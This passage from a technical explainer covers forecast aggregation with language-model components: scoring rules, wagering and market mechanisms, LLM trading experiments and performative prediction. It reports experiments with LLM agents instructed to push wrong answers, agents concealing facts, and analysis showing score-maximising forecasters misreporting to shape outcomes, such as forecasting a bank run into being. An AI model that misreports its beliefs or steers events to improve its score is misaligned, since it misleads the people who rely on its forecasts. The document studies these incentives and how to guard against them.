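If the company in the listing example files, the average Brier score is 0.087. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights on the forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.321, 0.333 and 0.346. These weights sum to 1 without rescaling, because the total weight gained by components that score better than average always equals the total weight lost by those that score worse.

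The update is incentive-compatible because a component's own score ℓ affects its new weight only through the term −ηπ(1 − π)ℓ, where π is its current weight. No rescaling step makes the new weight depend on the total, and the other terms depend on the other components and the outcome. The component therefore maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected Brier score, which it does by reporting its belief.

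With K components and a learning rate of √(ln K / T), regret over T questions is at most 2√(T ln K). For ten components and 1,000 questions, this bound is 96, compared with 34 for Hedge's general bound and 4.6 for the bound that uses the shape of the Brier score. Freeman and colleagues left open whether an incentive-compatible rule could match the Brier-score bound.

They also provide a version for a builder who can afford only one component's forecast on each question:

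1. Mix the weights with a small equal share γ/K for every component, so that each has some chance of selection.
2. Draw one component from these probabilities and use its forecast.
3. When the question resolves, divide that component's Brier score by the probability of having drawn it, and give all the others a score of zero.
4. Apply the Weighted-Score Update to these estimated scores.

The division makes the estimates right on average, because a component that the system rarely consults counts for more when the system does consult it. The equal share keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero. However, the resulting guarantee is much weaker. For ten components, the regret bound is 1,434 after 1,000 questions, which is more than the largest possible total loss. The bound only becomes useful after about 3,000 questions.

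Freeman and colleagues tested the methods on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 people predicted all 267 games. With groups drawn from these people, the Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as the standard algorithm it modifies, and Hedge did better than both. The single-forecast version did only slightly worse than its standard counterpart, EXP3, and much better than its bound guarantees. Every algorithm received the same reports, so the test measures how much incentive compatibility worsens performance when forecasters don't adapt, but not how much the builder gains when they do.

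### Components that plan ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update, a component that aims only to maximize its weight on the next question does best by reporting what it believes. A component that also aims to maximize its weight on later questions can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gain was negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues constructed.

A rule called ELF-X removes even this gain. After each question, the system holds a lottery for one point, in which a component's chance of winning is

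(1/K) × (1 − its Brier score + the average Brier score).

If the company files, the three components' chances of winning the point on the listing question would be 0.309, 0.332 and 0.359. For the next question, the system uses the forecast of the component with the most points so far. Another point always improves a component's chance of leading, and a component is most likely to win a point if it reports what it believes. The drawback is that luck plays a large part. With 100 components, even a perfect one can win at most about 2% of the points, while a typical one wins 1%.

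Frongillo and colleagues ask how many questions a contest needs to find a component whose expected Brier score is close to the best. They also analyse a simpler contest that draws the winner at random with probabilities proportional to e^(η × total score), the same weights Hedge uses. A slightly better total therefore raises a component's chance of winning only slightly, whereas in an ordinary contest it can turn a narrow loss into a win.

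This lottery is approximately truthful. If η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η from the component's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest among 100 components, where the contest must select a component within 0.1 of the best with 95% confidence.

| Contest | Questions that guarantee success | How close reports must be to beliefs |
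|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | 1,520, if all components are honest | No guarantee |
| Lottery with Hedge's weights | 166,000 | Within 0.01 |
| One point per question, as in ELF-X | 444,000 | Exact |

The first two numbers grow in the same way as the number of components rises or the tolerance shrinks, so Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does no harm. However, the guarantee still requires about 100 times as many questions. Few builders have even 1,520 resolved questions that all their components have answered, and a tolerance of 0.1 is much wider than the usual gap between good models. The numbers come from worst-case bounds, so a lottery may work with far fewer questions in practice.

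The same analysis applies to a system that updates its weights after every question. For ten components and 1,000 questions, Hedge with a learning rate of 0.015 keeps every sensible report within 0.06 of the component's belief, even if components care about their weight far into the future. The corresponding regret bound of 304 is uninformative for 1,000 questions, since a system that always answers 0.5 loses only 250. The limit on misreporting is more useful, because it shows that an ordinary algorithm with a low learning rate already removes most of the incentive to misreport. The proof assumes that components regard the questions as independent and do not change their plans in response to rivals' earlier reports.

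### Training language models on proper scores

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that the answer to a question is "Yes", and a language model in training earns 1 point for a right yes/no answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers "Yes" with probability s, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2s, so training pushes s towards 1. The 0.6 can then no longer be recovered from the token probability or from the count of "Yes" answers. A right-or-wrong reward therefore distorts forecasts in the same way as absolute error, which gives the same formula.

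If the model also states a percentage, a right-or-wrong reward does not depend on it. Training therefore does not directly make the percentage more accurate, and the number may drift along with other changes in the model's writing.

A proper score fixes both problems on a question with a set event. The better choice between the Brier and log scores depends on how training uses them. When the algorithm adjusts a token probability directly, the log score corrects confident mistakes much more strongly. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the event does not happen, the gradient with respect to its log-odds has a magnitude of 0.99 under the log score and about 0.02 under the Brier score. When the model writes a percentage and receives a reward for it, the Brier score is easier to handle because the log score can give an unlimited penalty for a single wrong "100%".

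Open questions, such as who will win an election, need a reward for the answer as well as for the stated confidence. One option is to give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of the confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, its expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The first term rewards the component for choosing the answer most likely to be right, and the second, the Brier score, rewards it for reporting its confidence honestly. If the log score replaces the Brier score, choosing the answer most likely to be right no longer always earns the highest expected reward.

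| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier score | Expected reward with the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right earns more by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence than by giving that best answer. This remains true up to a chance of about 65%. To prevent this, a builder who uses the log score has to limit its penalties or increase the reward for right answers.

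Some evidence suggests that language models respond to such rewards. In the debates that Zhu and colleagues ran, rewarding accurate confidence slightly raised the group's accuracy on questions with known answers. That doesn't show how well a single trained forecaster's confidence would match the frequency of real events. When Lin and colleagues jointly trained language models with adapters, a small individual log score changed what the models learned, but their tests also used multiple-choice questions with fixed answers.

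A builder can test the effect by training two copies of one model on the same resolved questions, one with a right-or-wrong reward and the other with a proper score. The two copies should then be compared on questions that resolve after training. Accuracy and calibration should be reported separately, because a proper score could improve calibration without changing the share of right answers. For example, lowering a forecast from 0.95 to 0.7 doesn't change which outcome has the higher probability.

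### What proper scores leave out

A proper score can be calculated only once the outcome is known. A component that forecasts the rate of colds in 2040 will receive no score for years, and some questions never get a clear answer. The builder could instead score the component against a later pooled forecast, but the Brier score would then reward it for predicting that forecast. If the later pool usually puts the chance 0.1 too high, the component will get the best score by making the same error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention a separate line of research, peer prediction, for cases where the outcome is never observed.

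A component may also be honest without knowing much, as when it has read nothing and reports the historical frequency. A proper score gives it some reason to learn more. Suppose a component believes 0.6, and a search would move its forecast to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chances. The search would lower its expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15, an improvement of 0.09. If training also subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each search, to save money, the component does best not to search. The builder must therefore scale the accuracy reward so that useful research still increases the component's total reward.

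The Brier score penalises small departures from a component's true belief only slightly. Misreporting by 0.1 adds just 0.01 to the component's expected score, so a small reward from another source can outweigh the penalty. If the component also gains 0.2 for each unit by which it raises its forecast, perhaps because users rate optimistic answers more highly, it maximises its expected reward by reporting 0.1 above its belief. Multiplying the accuracy reward by ten reduces the shift to 0.01.

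Influence alone is an even weaker reward. Under the Weighted-Score Update with ten equally weighted components and a learning rate suited to 1,000 questions, misreporting by 0.1 lowers a component's expected share of the total weight by only about 0.00004. Almost any other motive would be stronger, including a stake in the event itself, which matters most when the forecast can alter the outcome. An auditor should therefore examine everything that training and selection reward, because an incentive-compatible weighting rule governs only the reward that comes from the weights.

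## Wagers and markets between components

If a component's weight is based on its record, the weight is the same on every question, whether the component has just found a decisive document or nothing at all. A wager lets the component adjust its influence on each question. The component places a stake on its forecast, and the aggregator can use the size of that stake as the component's weight. The stake may be money if the components belong to different companies, or a number that feeds into a training reward.

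### Paying for a better score than the others

Freeman and colleagues took the payment formula for their weight update from a scheme called the weighted-score wagering mechanism. Each component submits a forecast and a stake w. When the question resolves, the component receives

w × (its own score − the average score of all components, weighted by their stakes).

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If the three components on the listing question each stake 1 and the company files, their scores are 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, and their payouts are −0.073, −0.003 and +0.077. Apart from rounding, payouts always sum to zero, so the scheme needs no outside money.

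Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, find two faults in this scheme when the components are language models. Both are easier to see if we rewrite the payout. Let s be the component's score, b the average score of the others and W their total stake. The payout equals

[wW / (w + W)] × (s − b).

The factor in square brackets grows with w. A component that predicts it will beat the others therefore stakes the maximum allowed, and one that predicts it will lose stakes nothing. This makes the stakes crude weights, because a component with a small edge stakes as much as the rules allow, just as one with a large edge does.

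The other fault is that the factor also depends on W, which may be related to the outcome. Suppose a component stakes 1 and believes an event has probability 0.6. It expects the others to stake 3 in total if the event is going to happen and 1 otherwise, because they will have found evidence of an event that is coming. The factor is then 0.75 if the event happens and 0.5 if it does not. The component's score counts for more when the event happens, so its best report is 0.69 rather than 0.6.

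### Why WALLA makes truth the best report

Luo and colleagues call their replacement WALLA. Its payout is

w(s − b − cw),

where b is a baseline that depends only on the other components' forecasts and stakes, and c is a positive constant that the builder chooses. The last part, cw², works like a tax that rises with the square of the stake.

A component's expected payout is w times its expected score, minus w times the expected baseline, minus cw². Its forecast affects only the first term, so for any positive stake it maximises its expected payout by maximising its expected score. Under a strictly proper score, that means reporting its belief. This holds even if the other components misreport, collude or stake more when they have evidence. If the component sees their forecasts and updates its belief, its best report is the new belief. In the example above, the component would report 0.6.

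Now let A be the component's expected advantage, meaning its expected score minus the expected baseline. The expected payout is Aw − cw². Its slope with respect to w is A − 2cw, which is zero when

w = A/(2c).

If the advantage is 0.10 and c is 0.5, the best stake is 0.10, which gives an expected payout of 0.005. Doubling the stake would reduce the expected payout to zero. A component with no expected advantage stakes nothing, so it drops out of the pool.

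The formula for the best stake applies to any forecast, including a poor one, so a builder can train a component to choose its stakes without retraining it to forecast.

### Two baselines and the cost of running them

The baseline in WALLA I is the average of the other components' scores, weighted by their stakes. In WALLA II, it is the score of the others' pooled forecast.

The difference matters because a linear pool always has a better Brier score than the average of its components, by the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two components stake equal amounts on forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9. If a third reports their average, 0.75, it beats the WALLA I baseline by 0.0225 whether or not the event happens. With c at 0.5, any stake below 0.045 guarantees it a profit, although it has added no knowledge. To do this reliably, it must know the other forecasts in advance, so sealed submissions give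 some protection.

WALLA II removes the certain profit, because no forecast scores better than the pool under both outcomes. Its drawback is that a component can profit when a rival improves. Suppose a component believes 0.5, while one rival reports 1 with a stake of 1 and another reports 0 with a stake of 2. The rivals' pool is 0.33, because their opposite errors partly cancel. If the first rival switches to 0.5, which the component considers correct, the pool falls to 0.17 and becomes easier to beat.

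In both versions, the payouts no longer sum to zero. Suppose one component forecasts 0.9 and stakes 0.5, and another forecasts 0.1 and stakes 0.1. If the event happens, the first receives 0.275 and the second loses 0.085, so the operator pays the difference of 0.19. Luo and colleagues prove that the operator's loss on one question is at most the squared range of the score divided by 4c, however many components take part and however much they stake. For a score between 0 and 1 and c at 0.5, the limit is 0.5. A higher c lowers the limit but also shrinks every stake.

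### What overconfidence does to the stakes

A component's best stake depends on its own estimate of its advantage, which may be wrong. Suppose one component forecasts 0.7 and another 0.95, and neither changes its forecast after seeing the other's. According to each component's own forecast, its expected score is better than the other's by 0.0625, the squared difference between the forecasts. Both therefore stake the same amount, and the combined forecast is a plain average.

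If the true chance of the event is 0.7, the second component will lose by 0.0625 on average, although its own forecast implies that it will win by that amount. Its forecast also implies an average gain of 0.0020 per question, but it actually loses 0.0059. The aggregator can't detect this error from the component's stake. With two components, stakes based only on current beliefs can't identify the better forecaster, so components must learn from past payouts when they tend to beat the others.

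Luo and colleagues added wagering to four small open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two models with medical training, Aloe and BioMistral). They left each model unchanged and trained a small additional network that reads the model's internal state after it has processed the question and outputs a stake. After each question, a component can calculate from its own payout which stake would have been best, and training moves the network's output towards that stake.

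This target sets stakes slightly too high. Suppose a component beats the baseline by 0.2 half the time and loses to it by 0.2 the other half. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. But with c at 0.5, its best stakes in hindsight are 0.2 and 0, and a network that learns their average will stake 0.1. Luo and colleagues note that their training method pushes stakes towards zero only gently, which they regard as a way to keep components participating.

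On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemma 2 was right 63% of the time and Llama 3.1 79%, yet both staked an average of 0.059. Gemma 2 was badly overconfident and lost 0.0093 per question. When the researchers corrected only Gemma 2's calibration, its average stake fell to 0.051 and its loss to 0.0045. Training a component on its own payout would therefore reward better calibration.

### WALLA against equal and central weights

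The researchers compared WALLA with equal weights and with weights from one central network that reads all the models' internal states. The table shows how often each pool's top answer was right.

| Questions and models | Equal weights | WALLA I | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of Aloe, one given the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| MedMCQA, four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
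| MMLU, four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| ARC-Challenge, four different models | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| PubMedQA, four different models, one given the relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| The same, with an irrelevant abstract given to another model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

PubMedQA covers biomedical research, MMLU many school and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge school science. WALLA closed between two thirds and 95% of the performance gap between equal and central weights without requiring any component to reveal its internal state. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 alone did slightly better than the WALLA pool.

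Luo and colleagues conclude that WALLA matches central methods, but it compares less well with them when there are more components. With four copies of Aloe on PubMedQA, WALLA I's Brier score was about 0.010 worse than that of central weights, and with twelve copies it was about 0.042 worse. This is probably because eleven uninformed copies each kept a small stake, and these stakes added up.

A synthetic forecasting test called BayesX shows why a stake should measure advantage rather than confidence. In the test, the starting probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and one copy of Gemma 2 sees a warning signal that can move the right answer towards 0.5. The informed copy's forecast is then less confident than the others. With four copies, the pooled forecast was on average 0.44 from the correct probability when weighted by confidence, compared with 0.33 when weighted equally. WALLA gave the informed copy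 the largest weight every time and reduced the average distance to 0.09. With twelve copies, the average distance was 0.41 for equal weights, 0.24 for WALLA I and 0.08 for central weights.

Correcting every model's calibration before pooling raised WALLA's accuracy on the fifth test in the table from 82.1% to 86.2%, higher than the accuracy with central weights. That comparison is uneven because the central weights were tested without the correction. On MedMCQA, the same correction raised accuracy slightly but increased the pool's calibration error from 7.6% to 10.6%. This increase in error may follow from Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident when the forecasts differ.

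Apart from BayesX, all of these tests use questions with known answers, and no model has more than 9 billion parameters. They show that models can learn when they have useful context, but they do not test wagers on real future events.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Each component acts once in a one-shot wager, whereas components in a prediction market trade in turn and can see the price that earlier trades have produced. A "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price can serve as the pooled forecast.

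A market among a few components may have no seller when one wants to buy. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this with an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price. If traders hold Y "yes" shares and N "no" shares in total, the price of "yes" is

e^(Y/100) / (e^(Y/100) + e^(N/100)),

and the traders' total payments are measured by the cost function

100 × ln(e^(Y/100) + e^(N/100)).

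A trader pays the increase in this cost. The number 100 is the liquidity parameter, and moving the price takes more money when this parameter is larger.

Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader wants to raise it to 0.7. It must buy 84.7 "yes" shares, which cost 51.1. If the event happens, the shares pay 84.7, a gain of 33.6. If not, the trader loses the 51.1. We can get the same figures without counting shares:

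- gain if the event happens = 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 33.6
- gain if it does not = 100 × ln(0.3/0.5) = −51.1.

The trader thus receives 100 times the difference between the log score of the price it leaves and that of the price it found. It cannot change the price it found, so on a single trade it maximises its expected profit by moving the price to its own belief. If it believes 0.7, moving the price there gives an expected profit of 8.2, compared with 6.1 for moving it to 0.6 and 5.4 for moving it to 0.8.

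Each trader starts from the price the previous trader left, so the market maker's total loss on these payments depends only on the first and last prices. If the starting price is 0.5, the market maker can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, however many traders take part.

The market price combines what the traders know only if each trader treats earlier prices as evidence, or if limited budgets stop traders from moving the price all the way to their own forecasts. For instance, a trader with 100 to spend can't push the price from 0.5 beyond 0.816. Otherwise, the final price is just the last trader's forecast, even if every trader is honest. If the price is 0.7 and the last trader ignores it and forecasts a probability of 0.6, that trader moves the price to 0.6.

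### Why Kelly bettors reproduce Bayesian weights

A market can also weight its traders by their wealth. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who bet with one another at a single price that balances purchases and sales. In their model, each trader ignores its own effect on the price and what the price reveals about the others' information. Each follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

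Suppose a trader has wealth w and belief p, and the price of "yes" is m. It spends a fraction x of its wealth on "yes" shares and the rest on "no" shares, which cost 1 − m each. A "yes" share and a "no" share together always pay 1, so holding both is the same as holding cash. Its wealth becomes wx/m if the event happens and w(1 − x)/(1 − m) if it does not. The expected logarithm is

p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x) + a part that does not depend on x.

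This is the expected log score of a forecaster who believes p and reports x, so the best choice is x = p. If the event happens, the trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m.

Betting only moves wealth between traders. If their total wealth is 1, the new amounts wᵢpᵢ/m must also sum to 1, so

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The price is a linear pool in which each trader's weight is its wealth. The change in wealth after each question is the same as the weight update in Bayesian model averaging.

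For example, two traders with equal wealth forecast 0.9 and 0.5. The price is 0.7. If the event happens, their shares of the wealth become 0.5 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.643 and 0.5 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.357. If each trader then repeats its forecast on the next question, the price will be 0.757. If the first event does not happen, the shares become 0.167 and 0.833 instead.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also bound the market's regret, which is its total log loss minus that of a given trader. The trader's final wealth equals its starting wealth, w, times e raised to the power of this regret. Because no trader can hold more than the total wealth of 1, the regret is at most ln(1/w). With ten traders who start with equal wealth, the limit is about 2.3 for any number of questions.

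Because of this equivalence, one trader tends to end up with most of the wealth, as one model tends to end up with most of the weight in Bayesian model averaging. The price is a linear pool, or weighted average, of the traders' forecasts, so the market cannot add up their separate evidence unless the traders update on the price.

### Traders that maximise expected wealth

The result depends on what the traders maximise. A component rewarded with its weight under Bayesian model averaging does best to report certainty, and a trader that maximises expected wealth has the same incentive. If the trader assigns an event a probability of 0.6 and the price is 0.5, every extra dollar it bets on "yes" adds 20 cents to its expected wealth, so it bets everything. A Kelly bettor with the same probability would bet a fifth of its wealth. Only a Kelly bettor certain of the event would bet everything, so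 the trader affects the price as if its probability were 1. By its own estimate, it has a 0.6% chance of surviving ten such bets.

The logarithmic market scoring rule does not have this problem as long as the trader has enough money. Each additional share costs more than the last, so a trader maximising expected profit stops buying when the price reaches the probability it believes. In the Kelly market, all shares cost the same, and only the logarithmic reward limits the bet. A builder who trains components on their trading results must therefore reward profit under the scoring rule, but the logarithm of wealth in a market with one fixed price.

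In practice, many bettors stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that such a bettor acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is its own forecast and m is the market price. Its influence on the price is then proportional to λ times its wealth, so a lower λ can represent doubt about its forecast.

In one simulation, 100 traders with fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. When they made full Kelly bets, the price closely followed the frequency of the event so far. When they bet only a fifth of that amount (λ = 0.2), the price followed a frequency in which each result counted 4% less than the one after it, which gave the market a memory of roughly 25 questions. This short memory makes the price noisier when nothing changes but could help when components improve or get worse.

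### Trading on private signals

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can learn from one another's trades. Three agents traded on whether a company would report high profits. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Every agent knew how the facts determined the answer but knew only some of the facts. The agents traded one per round, for three, six or nine rounds, under the logarithmic market scoring rule with a liquidity parameter of 100.

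In the easy version, the company succeeds if at least two of three facts are "yes". All three are "yes", and each agent knows one of them. The first agent should move the price to 0.75. The second can infer from that price that the first fact is "yes", and since its own fact is also "yes", it should move the price to 1.

In the medium and hard versions, the answer is "yes" only if all three facts are "yes". In the medium version, the last agent knows that its own fact is "no", so the answer is "no". In the hard version, all three facts are "yes", and the price should move from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.

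In the very hard version, the answer is "yes" only if exactly two facts are "yes", and each agent knows the two facts assigned to the others. All three facts are "yes", so the answer is "no". The first agent sees two "yes" facts and should set the price at 0.5. From that price, the others can infer that the two facts it saw are not both "no". The second agent should also leave the price at 0.5. If the third fact were "no", the second agent could work out the answer, so the last agent can infer from the unchanged price that the third fact is "yes" and move the price to 0.

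Twelve teams, drawn from eight models available in January 2026, traded in 1,772 markets. The table compares the median market with two ways of pooling the forecasts that perfect reasoners would make from their private facts alone. All figures are probabilities assigned to the correct answer.

| Version | Plain average | Adding log-odds and removing the extra priors | Median market |
|---|---|---|---|
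| Easy | 0.75 | 0.96 | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The market's advantage is clearest in the hard version, where the facts matter only in combination. No agent's forecast is above 0.25, so a weighted average of the forecasts could not exceed 0.25 either, yet the median market price reached 0.73.

The median does not reflect the many markets that failed badly. The average squared error of the final price was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. In the very hard version, over 19% of markets ended with a price that put almost all the probability on the wrong answer. More capable teams had fewer such failures, but their typical market was no more accurate.

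A 2012 theorem by Ostrovsky implies that rational traders would eventually reach the right price in all four versions, whatever the starting price and whether or not they planned ahead. Public comments, longer markets and instructions to think strategically made no detectable difference to accuracy. Galanis had predicted this from the theorem, but it could also mean that the models could not take advantage of these changes. Telling agents in 1,728 further markets what had happened in the first group did not improve accuracy either.

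The agents' comments support the second explanation. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. A language model judged that agents often concealed their facts in early comments. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which the prompt named as possible final rounds, even when the market lasted nine rounds. The first two agents did not become more open on their own last turn, when honesty could no longer hurt them.

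In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier teams in the three easier versions, but in the very hard version the price ended within 0.1 of the right answer in 16.7% of markets, compared with 18.7% for the earlier teams. The newer models' failures were less harmful because prices more often stayed near 0.5 instead of reaching the wrong extreme.

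### Honest and dishonest agents

A market may also limit the harm from a component that deliberately pushes the system toward wrong answers, because it loses money on bad bets. Begin and colleagues compared markets with debates among ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some of which were instructed to identify the right answer and support the other one. In the markets, each agent started with $100 and carried its gains and losses from one question to the next over 50 questions.

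| Honest agents | Dishonest agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market with one dishonest agent but worse with nine. A likely reason is that a debate starts afresh on each question, so there are always nine misleading arguments against one honest one. In the market, agents that bet against right answers lose money and have less influence on later questions.

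Only the last row shows a clear difference; in the other three, the margins of error overlap. The paper also gives 67.6% as the accuracy of a market with no dishonest agents, so the first row may not describe the mixed group. None of these markets matched the 70.2% accuracy of a single honest agent, partly because the copies' errors are highly correlated.

The market figures also depend on an artificial betting rule. An agent bet only if its stated confidence exceeded the price, and it spent a share of its wealth equal to the difference. The agents' stated confidence was usually between 0.9 and 1, whether they were right or wrong. If the price were 0.5, an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would spend $45 and move the price to 0.68. Better-calibrated traders might produce a different result.

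In another test, dishonest agents skipped a bet when the price of the right answer was already above 0.65. With eight dishonest agents, market accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues take this as evidence that a market can deter attackers. But a real attacker would have to guess which answer was right, and one that cared more about damaging the forecast than keeping its money would have no reason to skip the bet.

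### Markets inside a system with one owner

An owner who controls every component rarely needs a market. If the components would act as Kelly bettors, the owner can use Bayesian model averaging or stacking to weight them directly from their track records. If the components hold different facts, the owner can give all the facts to one model. In the very hard version of Galanis's experiment, an agent with all three facts would only have to count them. Rewarding agents for trading profit, by contrast, gives them a reason to hide what they know.

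Trading is slow because a nine-round market takes nine model calls in sequence. The owner must also choose the liquidity, budgets and trading order, and a poor choice can distort the price.

Wagers offer less protection if the owner trains the components together. Under the weighted-score mechanism, the payouts always sum to zero, so training on the total would give no signal. Under WALLA I with equal stakes, the total is the tax, which doesn't depend on the forecasts. Each component must therefore learn from its own payout.

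WALLA is more useful when the components belong to different companies that won't reveal their data or internal states, because it needs only one forecast and one stake from each component. The operator should make the payouts large enough to outweigh the components' other motives. With a stake of 0.10, a component loses only 0.001 if it misreports its forecast by 0.1, and 0.005 if it doubles its stake to gain influence.

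A continuing market makes most sense when outside components join and leave and receive evidence at different times, because its latest price can be used as a forecast at any moment. Before adopting one, the operator should compare it with a recalibrated weighted average that uses the same number of model calls, measuring extreme failures as well as typical accuracy.

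## Forecasts that change what they predict

A strictly proper score rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. The assumption fails when the system or the people who read its output act on the pooled forecast. A forecast that influences its own outcome is called performative.

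### How the Brier score rewards a false report

Suppose that banks and investors read the system's forecast on the listing question, and that a high forecast encourages the company to file. If the system reports p, the chance of filing becomes

q = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Only a report of 0.6 is self-consistent, meaning it equals the probability it produces. But the expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the outcome is, plus the squared error (p − q)². When forecasts had no influence, the component could not control this uncertainty. Here the uncertainty depends on the report, and the sum simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p.

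| Report | Resulting chance of filing | Uncertainty | Squared error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The best report is 1, although the event then has a probability of only 0.8. The component loses 0.04 through inaccuracy but gains 0.08 because the outcome has become easier to predict. The effect is weaker under the log score, where the best report is about 0.82 and gives the event a probability of 0.71.

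A component can influence outcomes through its forecasts without planning to. If a developer tries several prompts on live questions and keeps the one with the best score, the winner may be the one whose forecasts made outcomes more certain. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this kind of selection among the ways the problem could arise. Another is a model that compares possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. Training on old questions doesn't directly reward influence, because the outcomes are already fixed, but a model trained this way may still take its influence into account once it has some.

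### How far the best report can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that switching to another proper score does not solve the problem. For every strictly proper score and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which that probability is the only self-consistent report but another report scores better. They also consider the response curve, which gives the event's probability for each report. If the curve is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring report almost never equals the resulting probability unless that report is 0 or 1.

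In the listing case, moving the report from 0.6 to 0.61 creates an error of 0.005, whose square adds 0.000025 to the expected penalty. The same move lowers the uncertainty, and so the penalty, by about 0.001. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to the square of its size, while the gain from influencing the outcome is proportional to the size itself, so some misreport nearly always improves the score.

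They also limit how large the error can be. Let α be the influence, the amount by which the event's probability rises for each unit by which the report rises. The expected Brier score is q(1 − 2p) + p², and setting its slope to zero gives

p − q = α(p − 0.5).

This is the error when the best report is between 0 and 1, and an upper limit on the error when the best report is 0 or 1. With an influence of 0.5 and a report of 1, the error can be at most 0.25, and in the listing case it is 0.2. If the chance of filing were 0.48 + 0.2p instead, the self-consistent report would still be 0.6, but the best report would be 0.633 and the resulting chance 0.607. Weak influence therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on a yes/no question.

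For other proper scores, the limit on the error depends on a curve that shows the expected score of an honest report at each probability. The limit is the influence multiplied by the curve's slope and divided by its curvature. An exponential curve keeps this ratio equally small everywhere, so on yes/no questions a builder who knows the maximum influence can make the error as small as desired. However, the reward is then very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which an expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that the stakes vary in this way under every score with this guarantee, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

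They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the Brier score. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10. In these simulations the probabilities changed linearly with the forecast, so this figure is only a rough guide to real cases.

### When several forecasts are self-consistent

If more than one forecast would be accurate once reported, honesty alone does not determine which one the system should report. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, meaning that each would make the probability of a run equal to the number reported. Reports of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although one describes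 a fairly safe bank and the other a likely collapse.

The report with the best expected score is worse than either. With the response curve in the example, a report of 1 makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected Brier score of 0.054. Every lower forecast scores worse, so a component that maximises its expected score will report 1 and largely cause the run.

One remedy is to retrain the component repeatedly on the latest outcomes while treating those outcomes as fixed, so that it does not optimise its influence on them. In the listing case, a first report of 0.5 leads to a frequency of 0.55, which becomes the next report. Later reports are 0.575 and 0.588, approaching 0.6. If there are several self-consistent reports, the starting point determines which one the process reaches. Retraining does not reward the component for reaching the most extreme one, but it also does not select for the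 one that is best for people.

### What pooling changes

Each component in a large pool influences the event less than the whole pool does. If the listing forecast is an equal average of ten components, each component's influence is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the pool. When each one chooses the forecast that is best for its own Brier score, all ten report 0.611 and the event has a probability of 0.606. With two components, both report 0.70 and the probability is 0.65. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets, where prices come close to a self-consistent forecast if every trader has little weight.

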